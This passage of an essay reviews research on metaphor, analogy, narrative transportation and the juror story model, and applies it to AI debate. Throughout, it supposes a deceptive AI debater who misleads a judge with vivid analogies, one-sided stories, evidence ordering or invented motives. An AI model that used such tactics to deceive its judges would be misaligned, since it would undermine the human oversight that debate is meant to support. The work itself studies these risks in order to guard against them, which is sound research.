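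In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky blamed one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, which everyone had been counting as enforcement. In the earlier studies, people had placed these programmes at an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but by 2014 the average was 37. When the researchers counted the programmes as reform and combined Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0% of people who read "beast" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 29.6% of those who read "virus".

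Reclassifying an answer after a failed replication is a reason for suspicion, even though 242 separate participants provided the new ratings. A cleaner test in the same paper left out neighbourhood watch and asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. In the "beast" group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the "virus" group. The difference was barely statistically significant.

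The metaphor probably influences people, but by a few percentage points rather than the 18 in the first experiment. Across the reply's main comparisons, the effect size (Cohen's w, for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium) was between 0.09 and 0.16. Political affiliation mattered far more. In the two-option experiment, 70.7% of Republicans preferred patrols, compared with 48.8% of Democrats. The metaphor's effect was also measured by comparing two metaphors that shift opinion in opposite directions, so a debater who replaced plain language with one metaphor might gain less than the full difference.

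A shift of a few points could still decide a close debate. But the experiments measured which policy people preferred, a question with no right answer, so they cannot show whether metaphors favour true conclusions or false ones. Few studies of analogy or metaphor have compared the two.

### Answering an analogy

People who are wary of persuasion may still be swayed by analogies. In *Promotional phrases as analogical questions*, Ku and Chen (2020) ran four experiments on advertisements that used an analogy to ask the reader a question. Among people who were more alert to attempts at persuasion, these advertisements worked better than ones with no analogy. Ku and Chen argue that the analogy makes the intended claim easier to infer, which makes readers less defensive. However, alert readers were less impressed when the source of the analogy was a weak example or came from a dissimilar field.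 Less alert readers did not show this pattern.

Ku and Chen's readers had no opponent to point out what was wrong with the analogy, and neither did participants in the experiments on memory and crime. This makes the experiments closer to consultancy than to debate. The closest they come to including a reply is one experiment in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which participants compared the two crime metaphors. They could tell that "virus" suggested reform and "beast" suggested enforcement. Seeing an alternative may therefore help people notice which conclusion a metaphor suggests, but the experiment didn't test whether noticing this makes them less likely to accept that conclusion.

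An opponent can answer a misleading analogy with a counter-analogy instead of explaining why it fails. The honest debater might say that leaving milk out is less like leaving a car unlocked than like leaving a tap running into a blocked sink, because the damage builds up all night without anyone else's help. The sink is as easy to picture as the car, and it draws attention to the difference that matters. But if an opening metaphor shapes how people understand everything after it, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest, the counter-analogy could come too late, because the judge may already have interpreted the evidence to fit the first comparison. A deceptive debater can also use the same tactic against a sound analogy, which would leave a judge who knows nothing about milk with two vivid comparisons and no way to choose between them.

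An analogy that helps a student begin to understand something can also leave the student with a lasting mistake. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues described this among medical students in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1989). A rowing crew is a good way to picture the many tiny units that pull inside a muscle fibre, but rowers pull in time with one another and the units do not. The rowing crew also doesn't show how a fibre changes shape. For that, a teacher can add a woven finger trap, which gets narrower as it stretches and will only stretch so far. Spiro and colleagues recommended giving students several analogies, each chosen to correct or complete the others, and explaining where each one fails.

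The method depends on a teacher who understands muscles and wants the student to understand them too. In a debate, the judge hears analogies from two advocates who each want to win, and only the honest one has any reason to explain where the analogies are inaccurate.

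## How absorption in a story changes beliefs

People who are deeply absorbed in a story, a state psychologists call transportation, may stop checking whether it supports the conclusion they draw from it. If so, a deceptive debater gains more by telling the judge about Rosa, her double shift and her healthy son than by reporting that a boy once drank milk left out overnight and was fine. Experiments have found that stories can change people's beliefs, sometimes even after readers learn that the story was false. It is much less clear that stories change beliefs more than a plain statement of the same case would.

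### What transportation is

The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader of a story to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses contact with parts of it for a while, and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed this comparison into a theory of transportation, a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the events of the story. Someone weighing an argument uses their own opinions, knowledge and experience to evaluate each point. A transported reader is less aware of these, including facts that contradict the story.

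Absorption might change beliefs by reducing counterarguing, the silent objections people raise to a message as they take it in. Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's suggestion that people believe what they read by default and need further effort to disbelieve it. A reader who wants to know what happens next has little wish to stop and make that effort. Imagery may matter too, because people who have vividly pictured an event may treat it somewhat like one they have lived through. Readers also become attached to characters and may then give more weight to what those characters believe or suffer.

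Researchers usually measure transportation with a questionnaire that Green and Brock devised. After finishing a story, readers rate fifteen statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 15 and 105. The statements cover matters such as whether readers could easily picture the events, whether their mind wandered, and whether the story affected them emotionally. To check that the scale responds to the story, Green and Brock took an account of a girl's murder in a shopping mall and rewrote it so that she got the giggles while a clown blew bubbles. The average score was 73.9 for the original and 62.3 for the rewritten version.

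Even absorbed readers keep some awareness of the real world. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review research showing that viewers' attention rises and falls during a film. In one study they cite, the people most absorbed in a story also thought more about themselves and the real world. An absorbed judge may therefore still be able to use some of what they know to test what a debater implies.

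### Four experiments on absorption and belief

Green and Brock adapted the murder story, which they used in their first three experiments, from a true account in a bestselling book about how people die. A college student takes her little sister Katie to the mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the child to death. Readers can easily infer that malls are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, though these claims are not in the text. Neither conclusion follows, because one murder is almost no evidence of how often such murders happen.

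In the first experiment, 97 students read the story and answered questions about the beliefs it implied. The researchers compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed readers thought fatal stabbings were more frequent, scoring 11.4 against 10.3 on an index made from two questions with eight possible answers each. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two halves did not differ reliably in their belief that the world is just.

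Green and Brock also tested whether existing beliefs explain absorption, since someone who already fears malls might find the story more gripping. They recorded the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before the reading, and those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

The researchers had also asked the students to list their thoughts while reading, expecting objections, but got reactions such as "Horrifying", which they could not classify as agreement or disagreement. So in the second experiment, they had 69 students go back through the story after answering the other questions and circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 passages on average, compared with 10.5 for the others. Students who generally enjoy hard thinking circled no more than those who don't.

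The false notes students circled are the paper's best evidence that absorption suppresses criticism, but noticing mistakes could instead keep readers from getting absorbed. The sample was also too small to test whether students who circled fewer false notes came to believe more of what the story implied. Only one of the four belief measures differed reliably between the two halves.

Green and Brock tried to control absorption in this experiment. They told some students to imagine themselves as the older sister, as an actor would, and others to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. Neither instruction reliably changed how absorbed the students were. Some of those looking for difficult words said they got caught up in the story and could not keep looking.

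The third experiment had 274 students, so it could detect smaller differences. The more absorbed readers again thought violence was more common. They also saw the world as less just and agreed more strongly that crime does not pay. Their beliefs about psychiatric patients differed in the expected direction, but the difference was unreliable. Telling students to imagine being the older sibling again failed to make them more absorbed, so this experiment too shows only that absorption and belief are correlated.

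The fourth experiment, with 258 students, is the only one in which the researchers managed to change how absorbed readers were and then saw beliefs change. They used a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg without food. Each is hungry enough to kill the other, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read the story normally, and others looked for difficult words as they read. Those looking for difficult words were less absorbed, scoring 59.0 on the transportation scale against 63.8 for the normal readers. On a seven-point scale, agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship averaged 4.50 among students who had read an unrelated story or none, 4.65 among those who had looked for difficult words and 4.86 among those who had read normally.

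The word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the story, so it may have influenced them less because they took in less of it. Green and Brock adjusted for this in two ways, and after one of the adjustments the difference in beliefs was no longer significant. If absorption does explain the difference, having another task while reading offers some protection against a story's influence. Debate judges always have such a task, because they are reading to decide who is right.

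### Labelling a story as fiction

In all four experiments, Green and Brock presented the murder story to some students as fact and to others as fiction. It appeared either as a newspaper report or as a short story from a magazine, and in the third experiment some students read that it was a doctor's dream. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed the students were or to what they believed afterwards.

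However, many students could not remember the label, including about a third of those in the third experiment. Among students in the second experiment who remembered it correctly, those who thought the murder was real held beliefs closer to the story on two of the four measures. To address the memory problem, the fourth experiment required students to identify the label before they began. Nearly all of them remembered it at the end, but it still had no effect on their beliefs.

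Requiring debaters to label invented stories as hypothetical might therefore offer little protection. But the beliefs in the fourth experiment were about friendship and loyalty, which people can reasonably learn something about from fiction. It would be more worrying if a label made no difference to a factual belief, such as how many people get ill from drinking milk left out overnight.

### Beliefs two weeks later

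Readers have reason to doubt the claims they find in fiction, but they may forget where they read a claim before they forget the claim itself. If so, a story could influence them more as time passes, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested for this effect with 81 people in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a 19-page story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a prank. Its characters mention sixteen claims in passing, eight of them true and eight false, such as the false claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 read a story that did not mention any of these subjects.

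Reading false statements lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately afterwards, and by 0.61 points in a different group tested two weeks later. True statements had no reliable effect at either time. The gap between true and false statements grew significantly, from 0.34 to 0.76, but part of that growth came from the true statements. The increase for false statements alone, from 0.34 to 0.61, is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so the evidence that false beliefs strengthen over time is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

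This is one of the few experiments on stories to vary whether the claims were true, and only the false ones changed what people believed. Readers already knew that exercise is good for the heart, so reading it in a story could add little. The result does not show that stories favour a deceptive debater, because a debate judge does not know the answer beforehand and either side has room to persuade.

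Appel and Richter also had no group that read the false statements outside a story. Fazio and colleagues made that comparison in 2015, and according to Green and Appel, people reproduced more errors after reading false facts in lists than after reading them in stories. How absorbed people were in the stories did not affect the number of errors. Green and Appel suggest that absorption may matter more for what readers infer from the events than for what characters state outright. A claim's role in the plot can also make it more believable. In a 2012 study that Green and Appel cite, readers were more likely to accept statements that caused later events in a story than statements that did not, and the difference remained two weeks later.

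In a debate, a delayed effect matters less than whether a story still influences the judge after the opponent has discredited it.

### Stories exposed as false

Green and Appel describe a 2011 experiment with 160 participants that tested what happens when readers learn that a supposedly true story is false. The researchers told some readers that errors had been introduced by accident during publication, and others that the author had deliberately deceived them. Readers thought badly of the deceptive author, but in every group their attitudes remained closer to the story's than those of people who had not read it. The parts that readers marked as ones they rejected suggested that they had wanted to correct for the inaccuracies but had failed. The story influenced only beliefs it directly implied about drug use, not views on broader questions such as whether drugs should be legal.

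Admitting that a story is true but pointing out that it is unusual may not work well either. Green and Appel report that in a 1999 study, Strange and Leung told some readers that a story about a student leaving high school was not typical. The story still influenced those readers' beliefs about why students drop out. An honest debater would most naturally reply to the story of Rosa's son by saying that one healthy boy proves nothing about milk in general, but a judge could agree and still feel reassured.

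In *Learning From False Stories*, the economists Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) measured this kind of leftover influence more precisely. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had given a fictitious company a favourable evaluation, starting from 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict that the company was good or bad, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism, for instance about the company's exceptional leaders. They then learned whether the analyst had been describing this company or a different one. If it was a different one, they should have returned to 50%. The closer their estimates were to the truth, the better their chance of winning a $30 bonus.

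When participants had read only the verdict, most of its influence disappeared once they knew it was irrelevant, and their estimates stayed only 1.3 points from 50 in the direction of the verdict. When they had also read the paragraph, their estimates stayed 4.2 points away. In another version, participants knew before they read anything that the analyst was talking about a different company, but their estimates still shifted by 0.5 points without the paragraph and 3.5 points with it.

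Musolff and colleagues propose that the paragraph makes people imagine the company and recall similar ones, which shifts their starting point. When they learn that the verdict was irrelevant, they can stop counting it as evidence, but they cannot fully undo the effect of having imagined a well-run company. About a third of the remaining influence came from participants who said the discredited paragraph had not affected them. Forgetting cannot explain the remaining influence, because participants answered just after the correction. In earlier work, by contrast, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) studied which stories and statistics people recall later and found that similarity plays an important part.

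The paragraphs in these experiments had no plot, although Musolff and colleagues call them stories. In them, an analyst praises or criticises a company at some length. When the researchers substituted neutral descriptions, the leftover shift fell to 1.7 points, which was not significantly different from the 0.8 points for a bare verdict. The one-sided evaluation seems to have caused the shift, and a rule against narratives would still allow a debater to write a one-sided paragraph of this kind.

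An honest debater who answers a story with another story may do no better than with a plain correction. Green and Appel cite a study in which stories reduced false beliefs about natural tobacco products, especially when the ending was emotional. Other experiments directly compared corrections in story form with ordinary ones and found no difference. The texts in those experiments were under 150 words, which may be too short to absorb anyone, but a debater's speech may not be much longer.

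### Stories compared with plain messages

Debaters barred from telling stories would make their case in some other way, so the effect of a ban depends on how much more a story persuades than a plain version of the same case. Green and Brock's experiments did not measure this difference, because their comparison groups read either an unrelated story or nothing.

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure giving reasons and evidence. Each study measured the effects immediately and again later, after about two months on average. The figures below give the story's advantage in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

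| | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Stories had a small but statistically significant advantage on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but no significant advantage on beliefs. A debate verdict is a belief, since the judge has to decide which answer is true. On this evidence, both deceptive and honest debaters might gain little by telling a story instead of stating the same case plainly.

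The result for beliefs is uncertain, however. Only five studies measured beliefs immediately, and the data are compatible with an advantage as large as 0.17, the figure for attitudes. All but two of the 14 studies were about health, where the plain message and the story typically recommend the same sensible behaviour, and none of the stories was meant to make a false claim look true.

Another meta-analysis, which Green and Appel cite, found that statistical evidence influences beliefs and attitudes more than stories do, while stories have more influence on intentions. The two meta-analyses differ on attitudes, but neither found that stories have an advantage on beliefs. This is surprising because a third meta-analysis found that stories meet less resistance than other messages, including less counterarguing, even when the attempt to persuade is obvious. People may raise fewer objections to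 a story without being more convinced by it, perhaps because a plain message can give them more reasons to believe it.

Absorption also explains less of the advantage than the theory predicts. Oschatz and Marker found that stories absorbed people more, but this accounted for only about 0.01 standard deviations of the story's immediate advantage. They found no such contribution at the later measurement. They caution that the estimate is imprecise because few studies had measured absorption.

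The same story may also affect audiences differently. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) examined transportation and counterarguing in three independent samples, using identical messages and measures. Two samples came from existing data and the third from a new, preregistered experiment. The routes from story to persuasion differed across the samples, and the researchers warn against broad claims about mechanisms that seem well established. A debate designer could not assume that a story that didn't persuade one group of judges would be harmless with another.

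### When other people can answer back

In most of these experiments, people read a story without hearing anyone else's response. Online arguments are closer to debate because other people can reply. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their minds. Seven people labeled 620 posts and comments by whether they contained a story, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that scored 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015.

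Comments that were more like stories changed more minds. Adjusted for comment length and differences between the people involved, the odds of a delta rose by a factor of 1.57 for each one-standard-deviation increase in the score. About one comment in ninety earned a delta, so a typical comment's chance would rise from roughly 1.1% to 1.8%. Comments did especially well when they made readers curious about missing details. Consistent characters and a clear order of events, which most people would look for in a story, added very little.

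The forum's users chose when to tell a story. Someone who tells the story of their own eviction may also know more about housing law, and that knowledge could be what persuades. Earlier studies of the same forum, including one by some of the same researchers, had found at most a weak link between stories and changed minds. A delta also doesn't show whether the new opinion was more accurate than the old one, so the study cannot measure the deceiver's net gain. Unlike a debate judge, the poster starts with a view to defend.

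Green and Appel describe a 2015 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which people read a story about two characters arguing over whether to allow demonstrations about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict on an Israeli campus. Readers who were more absorbed ended up with more moderate opinions, as did readers who identified with the character they had initially disagreed with. Those who identified with the character on their own side became more extreme. Absorption can therefore make people more open to an opposing argument if the story contains one, but a debater trying to win has little reason to include it.

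If stories mislead mainly by keeping people from thinking of objections, a debate opponent who raises those objections should remove much of the effect. But the experiments with discredited stories and company descriptions suggest that stories also leave an impression that survives correction. If so, the judge may accept the objection and still lean towards the wrong answer.

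## How jurors decide by building a story

At a trial, a police officer, a neighbour and a doctor might each describe part of what happened, often out of order and with gaps between their accounts. In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn this evidence into a story of their own and choose the verdict that fits it best. If people who judge AI debates do the same, a debater could mislead them without telling a story, by supplying evidence that they then assemble into a false one.

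### The three stages of the story model

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, divided the juror's work into three stages:

1. The juror builds a story from the evidence, filling the gaps with what they know about similar events and about how stories usually go. The story includes what set the events off, what the people involved wanted, what they did and what came of it.
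2. The juror learns the possible verdicts from the trial judge's instructions. Each verdict comes with a list of requirements about who acted, what they did, their state of mind and the circumstances.
3. The juror looks for the verdict that best matches the story. If the story doesn't meet every requirement for a guilty verdict beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit.

In one trial used in research on how jurors decide, a man called Johnson had killed a man called Caldwell and said he acted in self-defence. Jurors who believe Johnson was pinned against a wall must decide whether this counts as being "unable to escape", one of the requirements for self-defence.

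Jurors may also use a story to work out what the law means. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe how mock jurors in an experiment interpreted the rule that a person must "exhaust all means to avoid combat" before claiming self-defence. The jurors imagined what the defendant could have done before the fight, and often concluded that he had lost the right to defend himself because he should never have been there, which is not what the rule means. Many jurors also think of kidnapping as snatching a child and demanding a ransom, and they convict less often when a kidnapping doesn't follow that pattern.

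### What makes a story convincing

A juror may think of several stories that explain the evidence. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, proposed that jurors choose between them by coverage and coherence. Coverage is how much of the evidence a story explains. Coherence combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. A consistent story doesn't contradict itself or any evidence the juror believes, and a plausible one resembles what the juror thinks usually happens. A complete story has all the parts the juror expects, including the motives that connect one event to the next. Jurors are also more confident in a story if it is unique, meaning no other coherent story explains the same evidence.

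Suppose Rosa's son had been sick at four o'clock. The story that the milk made him ill covers what we know, agrees with the times and is plausible, because spoiled milk does make people ill. It is also complete, since we know Rosa gave him the milk because she couldn't afford another carton. It stops being unique when somebody mentions that three other children who ate the school lunch were sick too.

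A story can do well on all these measures even if it depends on an unreliable witness. Hastie and Pennington concluded that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of its sources and the strength of each inference. They advised trial judges to give jurors more guidance on both.

Jurors may also disregard evidence that has no place in their story. In 1995, a jury acquitted the former football star O.J. Simpson of murdering his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and Ronald Goldman. Prosecutors had presented evidence of his earlier violence towards her as the background to a killing in anger, but several jurors later said they had given it little weight. One told a newspaper, "This was a murder trial, not domestic abuse," and another blamed the violence on drinking. Hastie and Pennington argue that these jurors saw no motive connecting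 the earlier violence to the killings. This interpretation came after the verdict and relies on what jurors told reporters and wrote in a book, so it illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

### Different verdicts, different stories

For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), Pennington and Hastie recruited people from jury pools and interviewed them about their verdicts. The participants summarised the evidence as stories, and those who reached different verdicts had built different stories. They disagreed about what had happened, but didn't differ systematically in how they understood the possible verdicts or how strictly they applied them. However, asking people to explain a decision may encourage them to tell a story.

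The next experiment avoided this problem by testing memory. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), participants read 119 statements based on the Johnson trial, gave a verdict and then took a memory test they weren't expecting. Those who chose "guilty" remembered more of the statements from the prosecution's story. They also "remembered" more statements that were not in the evidence but could be inferred from that story. Those who chose "not guilty" made the same mistake with the defence's story.

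The mistakes resemble the ones Blanchette and Dunbar found among readers of analogies, who remembered implications as things they had read. However, the memory test can't show that the stories caused the verdicts. Pennington and Hastie acknowledged that participants might have decided first and then built a story to justify their decision.

### The same evidence in a different order

To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie made one side's story easier to build. They recorded a summary of the Johnson trial with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, and played it to 130 students. Some heard a side's evidence in story order, which followed the events as they had happened. Others heard it in witness order, the sequence in which witnesses had given it at the original trial. The prosecution's evidence always came first. This created four groups, and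 the percentage who chose "guilty" varied widely:

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same hundred statements, yet the conviction rate was 47 percentage points higher in one group than in another. Putting the prosecution's evidence in story order raised convictions by 15 points when the defence's evidence was in witness order and by 28 points when the defence's was also in story order. Putting the defence's evidence in story order lowered convictions by 32 points when the prosecution's was in witness order and by 19 points when the prosecution's was also in story order. Each group had only about 32 students, so we can't conclude much from the differences between these effects. The effects nearly cancelled out when both sides' evidence was in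 story order, with 59% convicting, compared with 63% when both were in witness order.

The students were most confident when they heard both sides in story order, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and it doesn't fit their model well. Under the model, two good stories should leave a juror less certain than one, because neither is the only good explanation of the evidence.

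The experiment shows that an orderly story can help either side, but not whether it helps the side in the wrong more, because nobody had established which verdict was right. The review *Jury Decision Making* describes this problem, which is common in jury research, as the greatest obstacle to assessing verdicts.

In 1992, Pennington and Hastie again changed verdicts by varying how easily participants could build a story from the evidence. Participants remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so better memory for orderly evidence does not seem to explain the effect. The ease of building a story also changed how much evidence about a witness's credibility influenced participants. A debater who arranges the facts well may therefore also affect how the judge responds to an attack on their source.

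Lawyers can use an opening statement to tell a story before the jury hears any evidence. In *What's the story?*, Hastie (2008) reports that this makes jurors more likely to reach a verdict that fits the story.

### Who goes last, and when jurors decide

The order in which the two sides speak can matter, as can the order of events within a story. German law gives the defendant the last word in a criminal trial, whereas in American federal courts the prosecution speaks last. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) tested the difference with an invented case about Hans, an employee accused of stealing from his company's safe. Participants read twelve pieces of information one at a time and could not go back.

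In the larger of two experiments, with 332 people, the evidence that came last had more influence. The researchers asked about half the participants for a provisional opinion midway through. In that half, an estimated 33% convicted Hans if the evidence in his favour came last, 45% if the two kinds were mixed, and 58% if the evidence against him came last. An earlier experiment with 221 people had results in the same direction, but the difference in verdicts was not statistically significant. Other research on trials is mixed, and some studies found that the side that goes first has the advantage.

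The provisional opinions didn't determine people's final verdicts. After reading only evidence against Hans, about 61% leaned towards convicting him, compared with 12% of those who had read only evidence in his favour. By the end, the group that had started out more hostile to him was less likely to convict than the other group. This is somewhat reassuring for an honest debater who has to answer a persuasive opening speech. But Engel and colleagues presented short, separate facts, without a lawyer to connect them, and opinions formed from a well-told story might be harder to change.

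People may rely less on stories if they have to give their opinion more often. In two further experiments in 1992, Pennington and Hastie had some participants judge the case once, at the end, and others after each block of evidence. Participants who judged it once behaved as the story model predicts, while the others adjusted their current opinion slightly each time. How complete the story was mattered more in the conditions where people were more likely to build one. In many AI debates the judge gives a single verdict at the end, which is when story-building seems to have the most influence.

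### Why a convincing story can be improbable

Each new detail can make a story more coherent, but it also adds something that could be false. Suppose a prosecutor says that a man quarrelled with his neighbour, wanted revenge, took a knife, waited outside the neighbour's house and struck first. Suppose too that each claim is 80% likely if the ones before it are true. The probability that the story so far is true falls with every step:

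| Claim added | Probability that everything so far is true |
|---|---|
| He quarrelled with his neighbour | 80% |
| He wanted revenge | 64% |
| He took a knife | 51% |
| He waited outside the house | 41% |
| He struck first | 33% |

Each step seems likely, so the whole story sounds likely, even though there is a two-in-three chance that at least one step is false.

Leaving out the desire for revenge would make the story slightly more probable. If the man quarrelled with his neighbour but didn't want revenge, there might still be a 10% chance that he took a knife, waited and struck first. That adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.6 percentage points, so the shorter version is about 34% likely. Removing a claim can never make a story less probable, because the shorter version is true whenever the longer one is. But jurors would probably find the shorter version less convincing, since it doesn't explain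 why the man was waiting outside with a knife.

If the prosecutor produces a letter in which the man swears revenge, the motive becomes nearly certain and the probability of the whole story rises to about 41%. A debater who invents the motive makes the story just as complete but no more probable.

If the man killed his neighbour deliberately for some other reason, the prosecution's story is false but a murder verdict is still right, so the probability of the story is not the probability of guilt. Jurors could also go wrong by comparing only the stories they have heard. Suppose the prosecution's story is 33% likely and the defence's story of self-defence is 10% likely. If jurors treat these as the only possibilities, the prosecution's story will seem 77% likely (33/43). They will have ignored the 57% chance that the true account is one nobody has told.

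Experiments also suggest that people don't decide cases by calculating probabilities. In *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, Glöckner and Engel (2013) greatly changed the probabilities stated in the evidence but kept the overall pattern of facts the same, and the conviction rate didn't change. Participants did respond as intended to instructions about how certain they had to be to convict.

People can also underestimate the probability of guilt. Engel and colleagues chose figures for Hans's case that made his guilt more than 99.9% likely, yet the final estimates of participants who had given a provisional opinion averaged only 53–64%, depending on the order of the evidence. People can miss how independent pieces of evidence combine into near certainty, just as they can miss how small doubts add up. An honest debater with a strong statistical case could lose for this reason.

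### How the facts can defeat a false story

Coverage can help an honest debater, because a false account may conflict with accurate evidence, while a true one never does. In the earlier example, the debater mentions only the milk's date, smell and dairy, so the judge assumes somebody kept it cold. That story covers all three facts, but not the fact that the carton was warm at seven in the morning. If the opponent mentions this, the judge has a reason to prefer the story in which the milk sat on the counter.

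Some legal scholars think comparing stories in this way is a good method for finding the truth. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, describes Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen's theory that jurors should ask how well each side's account, if true, would explain the evidence as a whole. Jurors should then choose the better explanation instead of assigning a probability to each element of the case.

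However, two incompatible stories can fit the same evidence. Griffin discusses the trial of Mark Jensen, whom a Wisconsin jury convicted in 2008 of poisoning his wife, Julie. Ten days before her death, she had given a neighbour a letter saying that Mark should be the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution said she was afraid of her husband. The defence said she was depressed, had learned of his affair, and planned to kill herself and frame him. The letter fits both stories, but one juror called it a "clear road map" to conviction. Griffin worries that a familiar story about an unfaithful husband may have led jurors to set aside doubts that the evidence justified, though she doesn't claim that the verdict was wrong.

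A debater can also fit inconvenient evidence into a story by claiming that somebody faked it. Simpson's lawyers argued that the police had planted blood and that the laboratory had contaminated samples, either of which could explain much of the physical evidence even if Simpson was innocent. Hastie and Pennington believe that Black jurors found the story of planted evidence more plausible than white jurors did because they knew of more police misconduct. They don't consider this an unreasonable prejudice, since nobody knows how common such misconduct is. An accusation of fabrication can account for almost any evidence, whether or not the accusation is true, so the judge has to decide how plausible it is.

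A story's coverage of the evidence is also little help if jurors don't check it. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) found that some people build a single story from selected evidence and don't acknowledge anything that conflicts with it. These people tended to choose more extreme verdicts and to feel very certain. Others compared several stories with the evidence and with one another. In *Evidence coverage and argument skills*, people on jury duty explained their verdicts in two shortened trials, and those most certain of their verdicts were not the ones who used the most evidence.

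Jurors may even change their view of the evidence to suit their verdict. Engel and colleagues had participants rate similar evidence in unrelated situations before introducing Hans's case. For example, participants rated how strongly an eyewitness report suggested that a particular person had brought a colleague flowers. When they rated the evidence again after giving their verdicts, their ratings had moved towards those verdicts by an average of 0.42 points on an eleven-point scale in one experiment and 0.57 in the other. The shifts are small, but they make a story seem to cover the evidence better than it did at first.

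An opponent can make a false story less convincing by offering a rival story, but a weak one may backfire. Hastie describes a 2002 study in which mock jurors were more likely to convict after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. Defence lawyers can instead attack the prosecution's story and rely on the presumption of innocence. An honest debater has no such presumption, because the judge of a debate has to choose one of the two answers.

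### What the model leaves out

Some people decide without building a story, and Pennington and Hastie never claimed otherwise. In a study Hastie reports, 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, three worked through the legal requirements, and two did neither. Only one of the 20 fully considered every requirement in the instructions. Hastie and Pennington also observed four trial judges, who built stories too but paid more attention to credibility and often chose a verdict by analogy, comparing the story of the case with that of one they remembered.

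Critics say the model doesn't explain how jurors connect specific pieces of evidence to a story. *That's not the whole story* (Connor Desai and Lagnado) points out that it also doesn't explain how people judge a witness's credibility or how this affects their opinion of the story. These omissions matter for AI debate, where an honest debater may need to show that the rest of the opponent's story depends on one false statement. *Jury Decision-Making* (Troop, 2023) adds that the model gives jurors' values too small a role and doesn't explain why a juror's mental summary has to be a story, since the same facts could take another form.

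Pennington and Hastie developed the model for questions about what people did and why. AI debates about detective puzzles or science fiction stories involve such questions, but debates about computer code do not. A judge deciding whether milk is safe may have no reason to think of a story unless a debater tells one.

Most of the experiments also stop before jurors talk to one another. *But did he know it was a gun?*, an analysis of real jury deliberations, found that jurors argued mainly through stories. *Storytelling Rituals in Jury Deliberations* (Rossner, 2019) used a video of a mock jury to examine how its members produced a coherent narrative together. Discussion could expose a story's weaknesses or help the group repair them.

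Reardon (2008), in *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, tested the effect of evidence order on groups that deliberated for about half an hour. Some groups centred their discussion on the evidence and others on the verdict. Among students, the prosecution's story was more consistent in the verdict-centred groups when the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and in the evidence-centred groups when the defence's evidence was in story order. Among members of the community, both results were reversed. The story model gives no obvious reason for this reversal, which may be due to chance, so the large effects of evidence order on individual students may not carry over to juries that deliberate.

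## How courts restrict analogies and stories

American trial judges try to leave lawyers free to argue but stop them from misleading jurors. A lawyer may compare the case with something familiar or present the evidence as a story, but courts restrict some comparisons and some parts of stories. Like the judge of an AI debate, jurors know little about the case beforehand and hear from two sides that both want to win. Courts have worked on this problem far longer than AI researchers have.

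### Recognising the Statue of Liberty

Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and some have used a picture to explain this standard. Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2009), in *People v. Katzenberger*, describes a California prosecutor who showed jurors an eight-piece jigsaw puzzle of the Statue of Liberty. When six pieces were on the screen, with the torch and part of the face still missing, she told the jurors that they already knew beyond a reasonable doubt what the picture was. She then added the last two pieces to confirm it.

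Jurors may convict even if some questions remain unanswered, but the analogy is false because they recognise the statue from memory. They have seen it many times, so they can fill in the torch and the face. They have never seen the crime, and the law forbids them to fill gaps in the proof with facts from outside the trial. A puzzle can also lose any two pieces and still be recognisable, but jurors must acquit if the prosecution fails to prove even one element of the offence.

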